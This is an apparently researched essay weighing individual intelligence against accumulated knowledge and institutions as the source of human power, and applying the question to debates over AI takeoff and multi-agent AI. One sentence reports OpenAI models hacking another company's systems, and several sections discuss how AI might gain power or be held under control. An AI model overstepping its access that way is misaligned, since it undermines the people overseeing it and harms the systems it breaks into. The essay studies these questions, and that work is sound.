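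The equation also leaves out the possibility that intelligence affects how fast K grows. If cleverer people had doubled K's compound growth rate, K would have grown a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Intelligence could therefore matter a great deal even if b were zero.

### Three readings

The decoupling reading holds that b is close to zero and that the growth of K hardly depends on I. If so, people of quite different ability should be about equally powerful when they have the same knowledge and institutions, and a society with more geniuses should not make discoveries much faster. The programs that bid at random and still traded almost as efficiently as students are some evidence for this reading.

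The threshold reading holds that a species needs some minimum of intelligence to keep and build on what it learns, and that above this minimum, further growth in power comes from accumulation. I^b then acts as a switch, off below the minimum and on above it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes a history that fits this reading, in which an ape ancestor was already highly intelligent but only moderately dependent on culture, and its descendants had come to depend on culture heavily by the late ice age. If the threshold reading is right, we should find a huge gap between humans and other apes, but little benefit from being cleverer than the average person.

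On the complements reading, intelligence and institutions each increase the other's effect on power. This is already built into the equation whenever b is above zero. A 1 per cent rise in I adds about b per cent to power, and that percentage amounts to ten times as much energy when K is ten times as large. Talented people and good universities should therefore each achieve more when a society has both.

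The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), describes a similar relationship in human evolution, in which know-how, language and cooperation each raise the value of the other two. I can teach you to fish and still know how myself, whereas if I give you a fish, I no longer have it. Knowledge is therefore worth more to people who can talk, and talking is worth more to people who know something and are on good terms.

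The random traders are also evidence against the view that institutions and intelligence complement each other. Good trading rules made cleverness less valuable in that market, so the rules substituted for thought. Institutions probably replace intelligence in some tasks and reward it in others.

### Apes and toddlers

To learn anything about b, we need cases in which intelligence differs. The largest differences in inherited capacity are between species, which makes the tests in which toddlers matched chimpanzees on physical problems but beat them on social ones useful here. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children who had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. The physical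 tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and the social ones concerned communicating with others, learning from them and understanding what they wanted.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

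The children weren't ahead on everything, and a later analysis of the correlations between tasks found no general intelligence factor, according to Tomasello and Moll (2010). A single number I is therefore too crude for comparing species. The children's biggest advantage was in learning from other people, which would have more effect on how quickly K grows than on what anyone can do with a given K.

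Toddlers are a poor guide to adults, but testing adults would have been worse in one way, because much of an adult's skill with physical problems comes from other people's teaching. Testing toddlers reduces this confound but doesn't remove it, since they too have grown up among talking humans.

Humans also designed and ran the tests, and each child had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect of whether the partner was a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their poor results. But the children beat the chimpanzees at some physical tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85 per cent against 61). The researchers concede that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including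 other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the general intelligence they were arguing against.

Even with a perfect test, we could not work out b by comparing humans with apes, because they differ in knowledge and numbers as well as in intelligence. Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If intelligence (I) rose in proportion to brain size, humans with the same N and K as apes would have 12 per cent more power if b were 0.1, and 243 times as much if b were 5. No ape population has ever had human knowledge, so we can't check which value is closer.

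The results are evidence against the strictest form of decoupling. The apes had grown up in close contact with humans, yet rarely copied even a simple solution. Inherited mental abilities clearly affect who can use accumulated knowledge at all. But intelligence doesn't seem to produce impressive technology by itself. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds. A weaver bird's nest, for example, is quite intricate.

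### Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries

Differences between people are far smaller than differences between species, but people can draw on the same stock of knowledge. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked 4,710 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and compared their scores with their later records in mathematics. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, and the average score was 16 out of 42.

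Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten departments to win a Fields medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That ratio is rough because only about nine contestants won the medal.

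These are some of the ablest young mathematicians in the world, and those who solved more problems still went on to discover more. This is evidence against a threshold beyond which extra ability stops mattering, at least in mathematical research. A threshold could still exist for farming or trading, where people mostly use methods that others worked out.

Agarwal and Gaule then compared people with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They also published 34 per cent less (about 29 per cent when converted exactly from logarithms) and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Coming from a poor country was associated with as large a drop in output as scoring 13 points lower, which is more than the standard deviation of 11 points.

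The complements reading predicts this, since the same talent produced less where there were fewer good universities. But several other things could explain the gap:

- Olympiad scores reflect practice as well as inherited capacity. Contestants from poor countries may train harder because a medal can win them a university place, so the same score could mean less underlying ability. Better training in rich countries would have the opposite effect.
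- National teams choose their members differently, and some may attract people who care less about mathematics itself.
- People from poorer countries may prefer, or need, careers that pay sooner.

Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than others to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. They could still be doing valuable work that leaves no trace online. According to VoxEU's *Invisible geniuses*, a summary of the study, the loss is greatest in frontier research.

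The study also doesn't fully test whether talent and institutions are complements. A full test would check whether an extra point makes more difference in rich countries than in poor ones. The main analysis assumed that a point raises publications by roughly the same percentage everywhere. The same percentage of a larger number is more papers, as the equation predicts, but the analysis assumed this pattern rather than testing for it.

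The comparison also leaves out everyone who never reached the olympiad. High-income countries had about 15 per cent of the world's people but won 64 per cent of the gold medals. Much of the talent that poor countries lose probably goes unmeasured.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) offers some of the best evidence that individual intelligence is not enough to explain human success. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the expedition off King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries, and everyone died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

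The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. But the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland had a similar problem at home. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that such things had existed but failed to reinvent them for about forty years, though their numbers were falling and the rivers were full of fish. They started using them again as soon as Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862.

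Intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge, but that doesn't mean b is small. In the equation, a tiny K means little power however large I is. Franklin's men and the Polar Inuit had too little knowledge to apply their intelligence to, so their cases fit the view that intelligence and knowledge are complements as well as the view that power is decoupled from intelligence. Amundsen still needed the intelligence to learn in two winters what the Netsilik could teach him.

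Copying can't have created the knowledge by itself either. Suppose working out the best way to hunt brings a benefit of 10 but takes 4 in effort, for a net gain of 6. Copying takes no effort, so the first people to copy gain the full 10. As copying spreads, more people copy others who also copied, and more of what they learn is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until it works only 60 per cent of the time, so its average gain is also 6. People are then no better off on average than if nobody had copied.

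Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, they can make small improvements to what they copy, or they can copy whoever is most successful. Copying the most successful person requires little intelligence beyond the ability to recognise success, which is the strongest argument for a low threshold.

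### Did anyone design institutions?

If clever people designed institutions, then K in the equation includes some of the effect of intelligence. Intelligence deserves less credit if institutions spread because groups that happened to have them did well.

Pinker thinks humans succeed mainly by reasoning about causes and cooperating. In his example, Yanomamö hunters in South America had smoked out an armadillo's burrow but couldn't find the animal. One pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. He then laid the vine along the surface to mark the distance, and they found the armadillo on the first attempt. They improvised part of this, but earlier generations had taught them which termite nests made the best smoke.

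In *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, Whiten and Erdal call the explanation based on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient", and add cooperation, language and culture. Pinker also includes cooperation and language, so the disagreement is largely about how much people understand about what they do.

People often follow useful practices with very little understanding of why they work. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish that can carry dangerous toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the taboo. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even plainly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but someone who copies everything can also learn a technique whose steps nobody can explain.

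Many inventions combine reasoning, accident and copying. Greenlanders couldn't shoot from their kayaks because the boats swung off course when they put down the paddle. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern like a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to break. Younger hunters copied him but made worse plates, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates worked there, and people improved them over the next fifty years.

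Institutions are harder to test than tools such as kayaks, but Pinker (2012) argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that leaders and reformers use their "highly nonrandom brains" to design them, for example to beat a rival group. He objects to calling the result natural selection, which acts on random copying errors and in which success means leaving more copies. Rome, for example, conquered its neighbours but didn't produce copies of itself that outnumbered other states.

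Henrich answers that theories of cultural evolution don't require blind errors. Researchers can build models with any mixture of insight, copying and noise, and find out how much each contributes. He also objects that Pinker's account of human cooperation can't explain why cooperation has grown so much in scale over the last ten thousand years. Pinker pointed out in 2010 that modern institutions don't come naturally, because people left to themselves favour relatives and defer to authority. That helps explain why large organisations need unusual rules, but not why people adopted those rules when they did.

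Insight adds more when good ideas are rarer. Suppose ten neighbouring societies each try one reform per generation, and all of them copy any that works. If half of all blind guesses are improvements, at least one society will almost certainly find one, so insight adds almost nothing. But if only one blind guess in a thousand is an improvement, and insight raises this to one in a hundred, the chance that at least one society finds an improvement in a given generation rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Copying spreads an improvement equally well with or without insight, but insight makes progress almost ten times faster.

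Some effects of reforms also take generations to appear, so people can copy the wrong feature of a successful neighbour. Dai Viet set up its southern villages deliberately, but nobody in 1698 was trying to make households richer three centuries later. People seem to have often designed institutions deliberately, but to have foreseen the results accurately much less often. This leaves some role for intelligence in choosing what to try, and a large one for trial, imitation and luck.

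### Is a society itself intelligent?

Some writers avoid the choice between intelligence and institutions by calling a whole society intelligent. Pinker describes science and technology as cognition "writ large", and corporations and governments as sociality "writ large". *The origins of human cumulative culture* uses the term "collective intelligence", and proposes that advanced human thinking evolved because people needed to pass on culture efficiently. If so, K helped to create I long before the Holocene, and the two were never fully separate.

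In the equation, this means combining I^b × K into a single number, J, and calling it the intelligence of society. J has grown tenfold since 10,000 BCE, but we can credit that growth to intelligence only because we have counted K as intelligence. We still don't know b, so we can't say what would happen if individual minds improved. Counting everything outside the brain as an institution is the same mistake in reverse.

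The term "collective intelligence" would be more useful if researchers could measure a society's intelligence separately from its power. South Korea is about 28 times as rich per person as the North, but without an independent measure, calling it the more intelligent society only restates that it is richer. To get such a measure, researchers might give groups from different societies the same unfamiliar problems and record how well they solve them together. If the group scores predicted later growth better than the members' individual scores did, collective intelligence would explain something that individual intelligence doesn't. Researchers would still have to find out which rules, skills or kinds of knowledge had produced it.

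## What have people arguing about AI takeoff concluded from this record?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable, and most of the argument about it is about how fast it would happen. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so people on every side look for precedents, and the biggest is the growth of human power. They disagree about whether that power comes from accumulated knowledge and methods or from the general ability of the minds that produced and use them.

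Suppose a company builds an AI that learns slightly better than any person. If power comes mostly from content, the AI still has to acquire medicine, mining, law and thousands of trades piece by piece, and other people own many of the pieces. But if power comes mostly from general ability, the AI may soon work out whatever it lacks and then improve on it.

### Many small innovations or one general ability?

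The first long argument about this took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly between Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they also debated it in person in 2011. ("Foom" is their nickname for a very fast takeoff.)

In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that our inheritance from the past is a huge number of innovations in cells, minds, and the habits of hunters, farmers and industrial workers. He saw most of these as separate pieces of content that somebody can add without redesigning everything else. Competition selects the useful ones, and trade and imitation spread them. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with many firms buying and copying one another's advances, so that no single project would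 leave the rest of the world behind.

Hanson expected fast change, but across the whole economy and not just in one laboratory. In his growth modes, farming sped up the doubling of world output about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about 67-fold. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between three and twelve weeks. His view of intelligence has stayed the same. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggests that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

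Much of the last ten thousand years fits Hanson's view. No inventor worked out farming, iron and writing alone, and the Polar Inuit couldn't reinvent the kayak even when they badly needed it. But people had to spread knowledge among themselves partly because each person can hold so little and takes decades to train. Hanson has to assume that knowledge would stay scattered even if a machine could hold far more of it than any person, and history has no example of such a machine. Sharing among humans also had limits. The Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands had muskets and the Moriori did not, which shows that one group can get far enough ahead to overpower another even when most of its advantage came from outsiders.

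Yudkowsky answered that human history leaves out the most important kind of feedback, in which the inventor redesigns itself. He made this case most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which the collected debate reprints. He argued that better tools helped people make still better tools, and growth accelerated even though the tools did almost nothing to redesign the brains that invented them. An AI that could improve its own design would have both kinds of feedback, so its growth should accelerate more.

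He compared relying on past trends to a mistake the economist Robert Lucas warned about in 1976. A pattern that held under one set of rules may break down when the rules change. On this view, trends produced by fixed human brains are a poor guide to what happens when brains can change too.

Whether Yudkowsky's argument works depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In an invented example, an AI doubles its research ability in 12 months. It can then do the same work in half the time, but each new doubling takes d times as much work as the last. The doublings take

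12, 12(d/2), 12(d/2)², … months

If d is 1.5, they take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and the endless series adds up to 48 months. In reality, a shortage of chips, power or something else would end it sooner. If d is 3, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows down even though the AI keeps improving itself.

We can learn something from the Holocene about how much harder each improvement in farming or engines was to find, but we can't learn this difficulty, d, for minds, because nobody was redesigning minds. Yudkowsky is right that the old trend might not hold, but a fast takeoff requires the further assumption that d is less than 2. If Kremer's model of population and ideas is even roughly right, the acceleration while brains stayed much the same also owed much to population growth, so it is better evidence about the effect of adding minds than about the effect of improving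 them.

Yudkowsky looked to fossils for evidence about better minds. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would have stopped enlarging them unless each increase led to more surviving children. The long growth of our ancestors' brains suggested to him that extra brain had become more worthwhile over time, presumably because the wiring had improved. This is a reasonable inference about apes and early humans, but brains had reached their present size by 300,000 years ago. Perhaps further growth would not have helped much, or perhaps it would have helped but required too much extra food and made births too dangerous. In the second case, the limit wouldn't apply to a computer.

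### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over Hanson's side of the argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Hanson had expected the first AIs to be copies of human brains, which came to look less likely as machine learning advanced faster than brain copying.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that people can usually make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the real thing. A slightly worse version of a very intelligent AI would already transform the world, so the change would be well under way before the best version arrived. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in* describes his test for a continuous, or "slow", takeoff, which is that world output must complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Even this "slow" takeoff would be much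 faster than any growth in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, while output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes some 23 years to double.

The human past seems to contain a counterexample to gradual takeoff. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, our ancestors were once about as capable as chimpanzees, and within a geologically short time their descendants had language, science and control of the planet. If tripling brain size had such large effects in apes, a similarly modest change to an AI might too.

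Christiano replied that natural selection favours traits that help an individual leave descendants in its present surroundings, not traits that will matter in a thousand generations. For a chimpanzee, leaving descendants has little to do with engineering. Most of the benefit of passing on knowledge also goes to others, so selection on individuals favours it only weakly. There may have been easy changes that would have made apes far better at building up culture, but that didn't evolve because they gave individuals too little reproductive advantage at the time.

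Christiano thinks AI companies will take each easy gain in usefulness as soon as it appears, because they want useful machines. He compares them to a dairy farmer, whose sheep give a little more milk every year. A farmer who breeds sheep only for wool may discover one day that a small change doubles their milk, but a dairy farmer would have found that change long before.

A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make* accepts that simple changes to apes must have existed, since humans evolved, but points out that the argument depends on whether people would miss equally simple changes to AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticises Christiano's reply, though it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

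Christiano's explanation of the apes is convincing, but his prediction about AI needs more support, because people can want something for centuries without making steady progress towards it. Western energy use, for example, stalled for a long time after the Roman era even though people still wanted food and fuel. AI companies spend far more on research than any Roman did and can test a new design within weeks, which makes smooth progress more likely. But they can improve steadily only on what they know how to measure. If their tests miss an important ability, they could overlook it as the wool farmer overlooked milk.

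Evolution built human brains slowly, but during the Holocene those brains produced civilisation far faster than evolution could build anything. Some people fear that something similar will happen inside an AI during training, which they call a "sharp left turn". Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that for most of the history of life, almost everything an animal learned died with it because genes couldn't carry it, and that culture removed this obstacle. Developers already train AI systems on the text that human culture has accumulated, so they can't remove the same obstacle again.

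Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a jump, and it explains well why human power grew so fast in the Holocene. It doesn't rule out a jump from another cause, such as a much better way of learning from the same text.

### Power instead of intelligence

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman makes almost all of the argument that institutions and tools made humans powerful. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and he credits their later rise to cultural evolution and industry. He is objecting to the argument that we dominate chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate us. He also says that almost nothing is known about how much intelligence contributes to science and technology.

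His first claim goes too far. Well before farming, humans had settled almost every habitable part of the world and were hunting animals much bigger than themselves, which no chimpanzee did. But he is right that most of the growth in human power came long after the brain reached its modern size and shape, so a capable mind doesn't become powerful straight away. An AI might take less time, because it would start with libraries and factories, which the first humans lacked. Whether it would also need the trust, property and legal standing that people rely on is a separate question.

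The best-known version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to spread over decades and remain under human control. They call AI "normal" because they think it will behave like other powerful technologies, not like a rival species.

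Their argument about human power starts with a common diagram that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person and a superintelligent AI along one line. They reject it because intelligence has no clear definition across species and no single scale. They also think the important thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have much better knowledge and tools. They write that, in a sense, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

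They infer that human ability has no fixed biological limit for AI to exceed. They would compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided, because AI is one more tool that people can use. They expect few real tasks in which an AI could do much better than people using AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards enormous amounts of fast calculation, so a human teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

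"AI as Normal Technology" argues that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did much better at either task, that would be evidence against the argument.

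Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They want to stop those capabilities from turning into power, with measures such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

They also think the outside world will slow AI progress. Researchers have to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car that makes mistakes while it learns can kill somebody.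 Some of the most valuable knowledge, about drugs or economic policy, comes only from trials on people, and no society will let AI run those as fast as it can.

The part about delays has good historical support, since institutions have often determined how much people gained from what they knew. The part about power goes beyond the evidence from the Holocene. Brains stayed much the same throughout, so we can't learn from that period what better minds would have added (the unknown exponent b in the equation for power). The conclusion that people who use AI will keep up with it also assumes that they will still have something to contribute. We can't infer this from the history of ploughs and printing presses, because until recently every tool needed a person to decide what to do with it.

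### The replies, and an answer

Scott Alexander and others responded in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and it expects this rapid improvement to begin within two to ten years. They call self-improvement the main point of disagreement.

They answer the claim that comparing intelligence makes no sense with a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, since a long, thin snake can be longer than a person but weigh less. Yet everybody knows that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about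 both Mozart and the shrew. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much power a given difference in intelligence would bring.

Alexander and colleagues also see no reason for the limits of skill to lie near the level of the best humans. The best person in a village of a hundred usually loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and again when websites found better ways to combine many people's guesses. At each stage, someone could have claimed that skill had reached its limit. They add that if selection did raise human intelligence over the past 10,000 years, then humans were not at the limit before, and a short burst of selection is unlikely to have brought them exactly to it. The evidence for such a rise is weak, but their argument doesn't depend on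 it, because evolution had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters at any date.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. If the human can always copy the machine's answer, the team can't do worse than the machine, so the comparison favours humans by definition. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he promoted teams of people and computers. For years these teams could beat the strongest programs, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. The blogger also asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. That is a fair question for anyone who credits human power to tools instead of minds, though copying, luck and large populations are part of the answer too.

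On the two predictions, oliviahelens reports that language models have passed the typical public forecaster and that, by the Forecasting Research Institute's extrapolation, they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams, so matching the best individuals wouldn't refute them. The post also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given some personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than people were. This is weak evidence against a prediction about self-interest, since people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

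Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They felt that Alexander had mostly failed to engage with their argument. He had treated human ability as fixed by evolution, but rejecting that idea was central to their case. They ask whether he thinks they believe a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They say that better polling and training improve forecasts and that AI will improve them further, so the limit they have in mind also moves. They claim only that huge amounts of computation don't improve forecasting the way they improve chess.

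This clears up one misunderstanding but doesn't settle the dispute. Alexander and his colleagues are asking how well any mind could forecast with the best data and tools, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether an AI would beat people who had the same data and tools. The improvement in forecasting from savanna-dwellers to pollsters supports their view that tools and training matter enormously, but it doesn't show how two different kinds of mind would compare if they had the same tools.

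They also explain why they had said so little about self-improvement. They argue that an AI that redesigns itself would still face the external obstacles to building and using powerful systems, and that no improvement to its own design can remove those. Alexander and colleagues had already objected that some of these obstacles depend on how well an AI learns. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so it wasn't inevitable that self-driving cars would take two decades.

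Suppose a drug takes two years to think of and eight years to test, and one drug in five works. Researchers who test them one after another will need 50 years on average to find one that works. An AI that thinks instantly but chooses no better cuts this only to 40 years, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If it also chooses well enough that half its drugs work, the average falls to 16 years, even though each trial still takes eight. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker where a better mind could tell in advance what will work, and so need fewer attempts. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

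## Would AI systems gain power the way human societies did?

Human power has belonged mostly to groups, yet much of the argument about takeoff is about a single AI becoming very capable. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect AI to follow the human pattern. They argue that no earlier "intelligence explosion" came from an upgrade to individual minds. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing how they served the wider economy, so that the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

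They think the next explosion will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Such a society would need its own institutions, with roles as well defined as judge, lawyer and jury, and with AI systems that check one another.

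Their history fits the Holocene better than earlier periods. The primate research they cite found that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. A larger neocortex improves individual minds, even if group life caused it. Alex DeCasien and colleagues also found in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. The scribe example has the usual problem with calling a society intelligent, since we have no test of the accounting system's intelligence apart from what it achieved.

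### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues rely partly on an experiment that two of them helped to run, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. It gave the same problems to ordinary models for comparison. Kim, Lai and colleagues then used another AI to check the working for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. For working of the same length, DeepSeek-R1's was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

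This could have been a side effect of reasoning well, so the researchers intervened in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and amplified it while the model tried to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The model's accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

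They also trained a small model on this game by rewarding right answers and a correct format. It began to question and contradict itself more, although they had not rewarded that. They first trained other copies on worked examples, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue copies solved about 38 per cent of the problems and the monologue copies 28 per cent. A copy trained without these examples eventually caught up with the dialogue copies.

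The evidence doesn't fully support the claim by Evans and colleagues that conversation "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. The interventions used small models on simple tasks, and the evidence about large models is only correlational. Amplifying surprise also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. Much of the benefit may have come from this checking, which doesn't require more than one voice. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

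Even if it is a discussion, it takes place inside one model. People need institutions to make strangers share what they know and listen to critics. A model that can hold the whole debate by itself would need such institutions less, so this experiment only weakly supports the idea that more powerful AI has to be a society of many agents.

### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi class large language models with institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that compress social information into a form people can use. A price compresses what scattered buyers and sellers know, as Hayek argued, and a census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. A language model compresses an enormous collection of text into statistical patterns, so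 someone who uses it is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote the text.

Compressing information always loses some of it, and the loss can favour one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could then mix good grain with poorer grain so that the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to organise against what looked like a technical system.

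Farrell and Shalizi question the idea that AI will let rulers have their orders carried out exactly. Officials constantly have to choose between goals that can't be measured on the same scale, such as winning a war and supplying civilians, and more computing power doesn't settle such choices. Officials will also adapt. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials learned to manipulate the statistics. If the leaders rely on AI-written reports, officials can manipulate the documents that the AI reads.

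They also call it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to prices and censuses, which can do a lot of harm but can't break into a computer. That comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions better than it suits agents, which companies now give goals and let act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

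### What AI doesn't have to repeat

As Pope pointed out, developers already train AI systems on the culture that people have accumulated. A new copy of a trained model has everything the original learned, while each child needs many years to learn a small part of that culture. The slow growth of human power in the early Holocene is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will gain power. But training on accumulated culture also supports one lesson people draw from history, since these models owe much of their ability to what others learned before them.

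A skill that one copy of an AI system has can also be transferred to all the other copies at once. In Henrich's model, small populations lose skills because most learners fall short of the person they copy. With perfect copying, even a population of one would keep its skills. But copying would no longer improve them, because in this model improvements come from variation among learners.

Identical copies may also have the same blind spots. If one mind has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent minds will solve it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but ten copies that always succeed or fail together still have only a 10 per cent chance. Real copies fall in between, because they choose partly at random and can work on different things. A million copies could therefore produce far fewer new ideas than a million people would, though they would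 spread each idea much faster.

The analogy with human societies is weakest where developers can improve the underlying AI system, since human power grew during the Holocene while inherited capacity changed little. The analogy is stronger for coordination, where AI agents have some of the same difficulties as human organisations because each agent can handle only so much information at once and learns what the others know through messages.

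### When do groups of agents beat one?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on six kinds of task with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, some with a coordinator and some without, in 260 combinations. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Best group compared with one agent | Worst group compared with one agent |
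|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a group of AI agents because some can study filings while others study news. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its computing budget on messages.

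Groups of agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. By a measure based on the extra work that mistakes caused, groups without any cross-checking multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. But groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The researchers gave each group the same total computing budget as the single agent. This is a fair test of coordination, but we can learn little from it about the effect of adding minds, because a new employee brings another brain instead of using part of a colleague's. The researchers' statistical model also explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, and all nine AI models date from 2025 or earlier.

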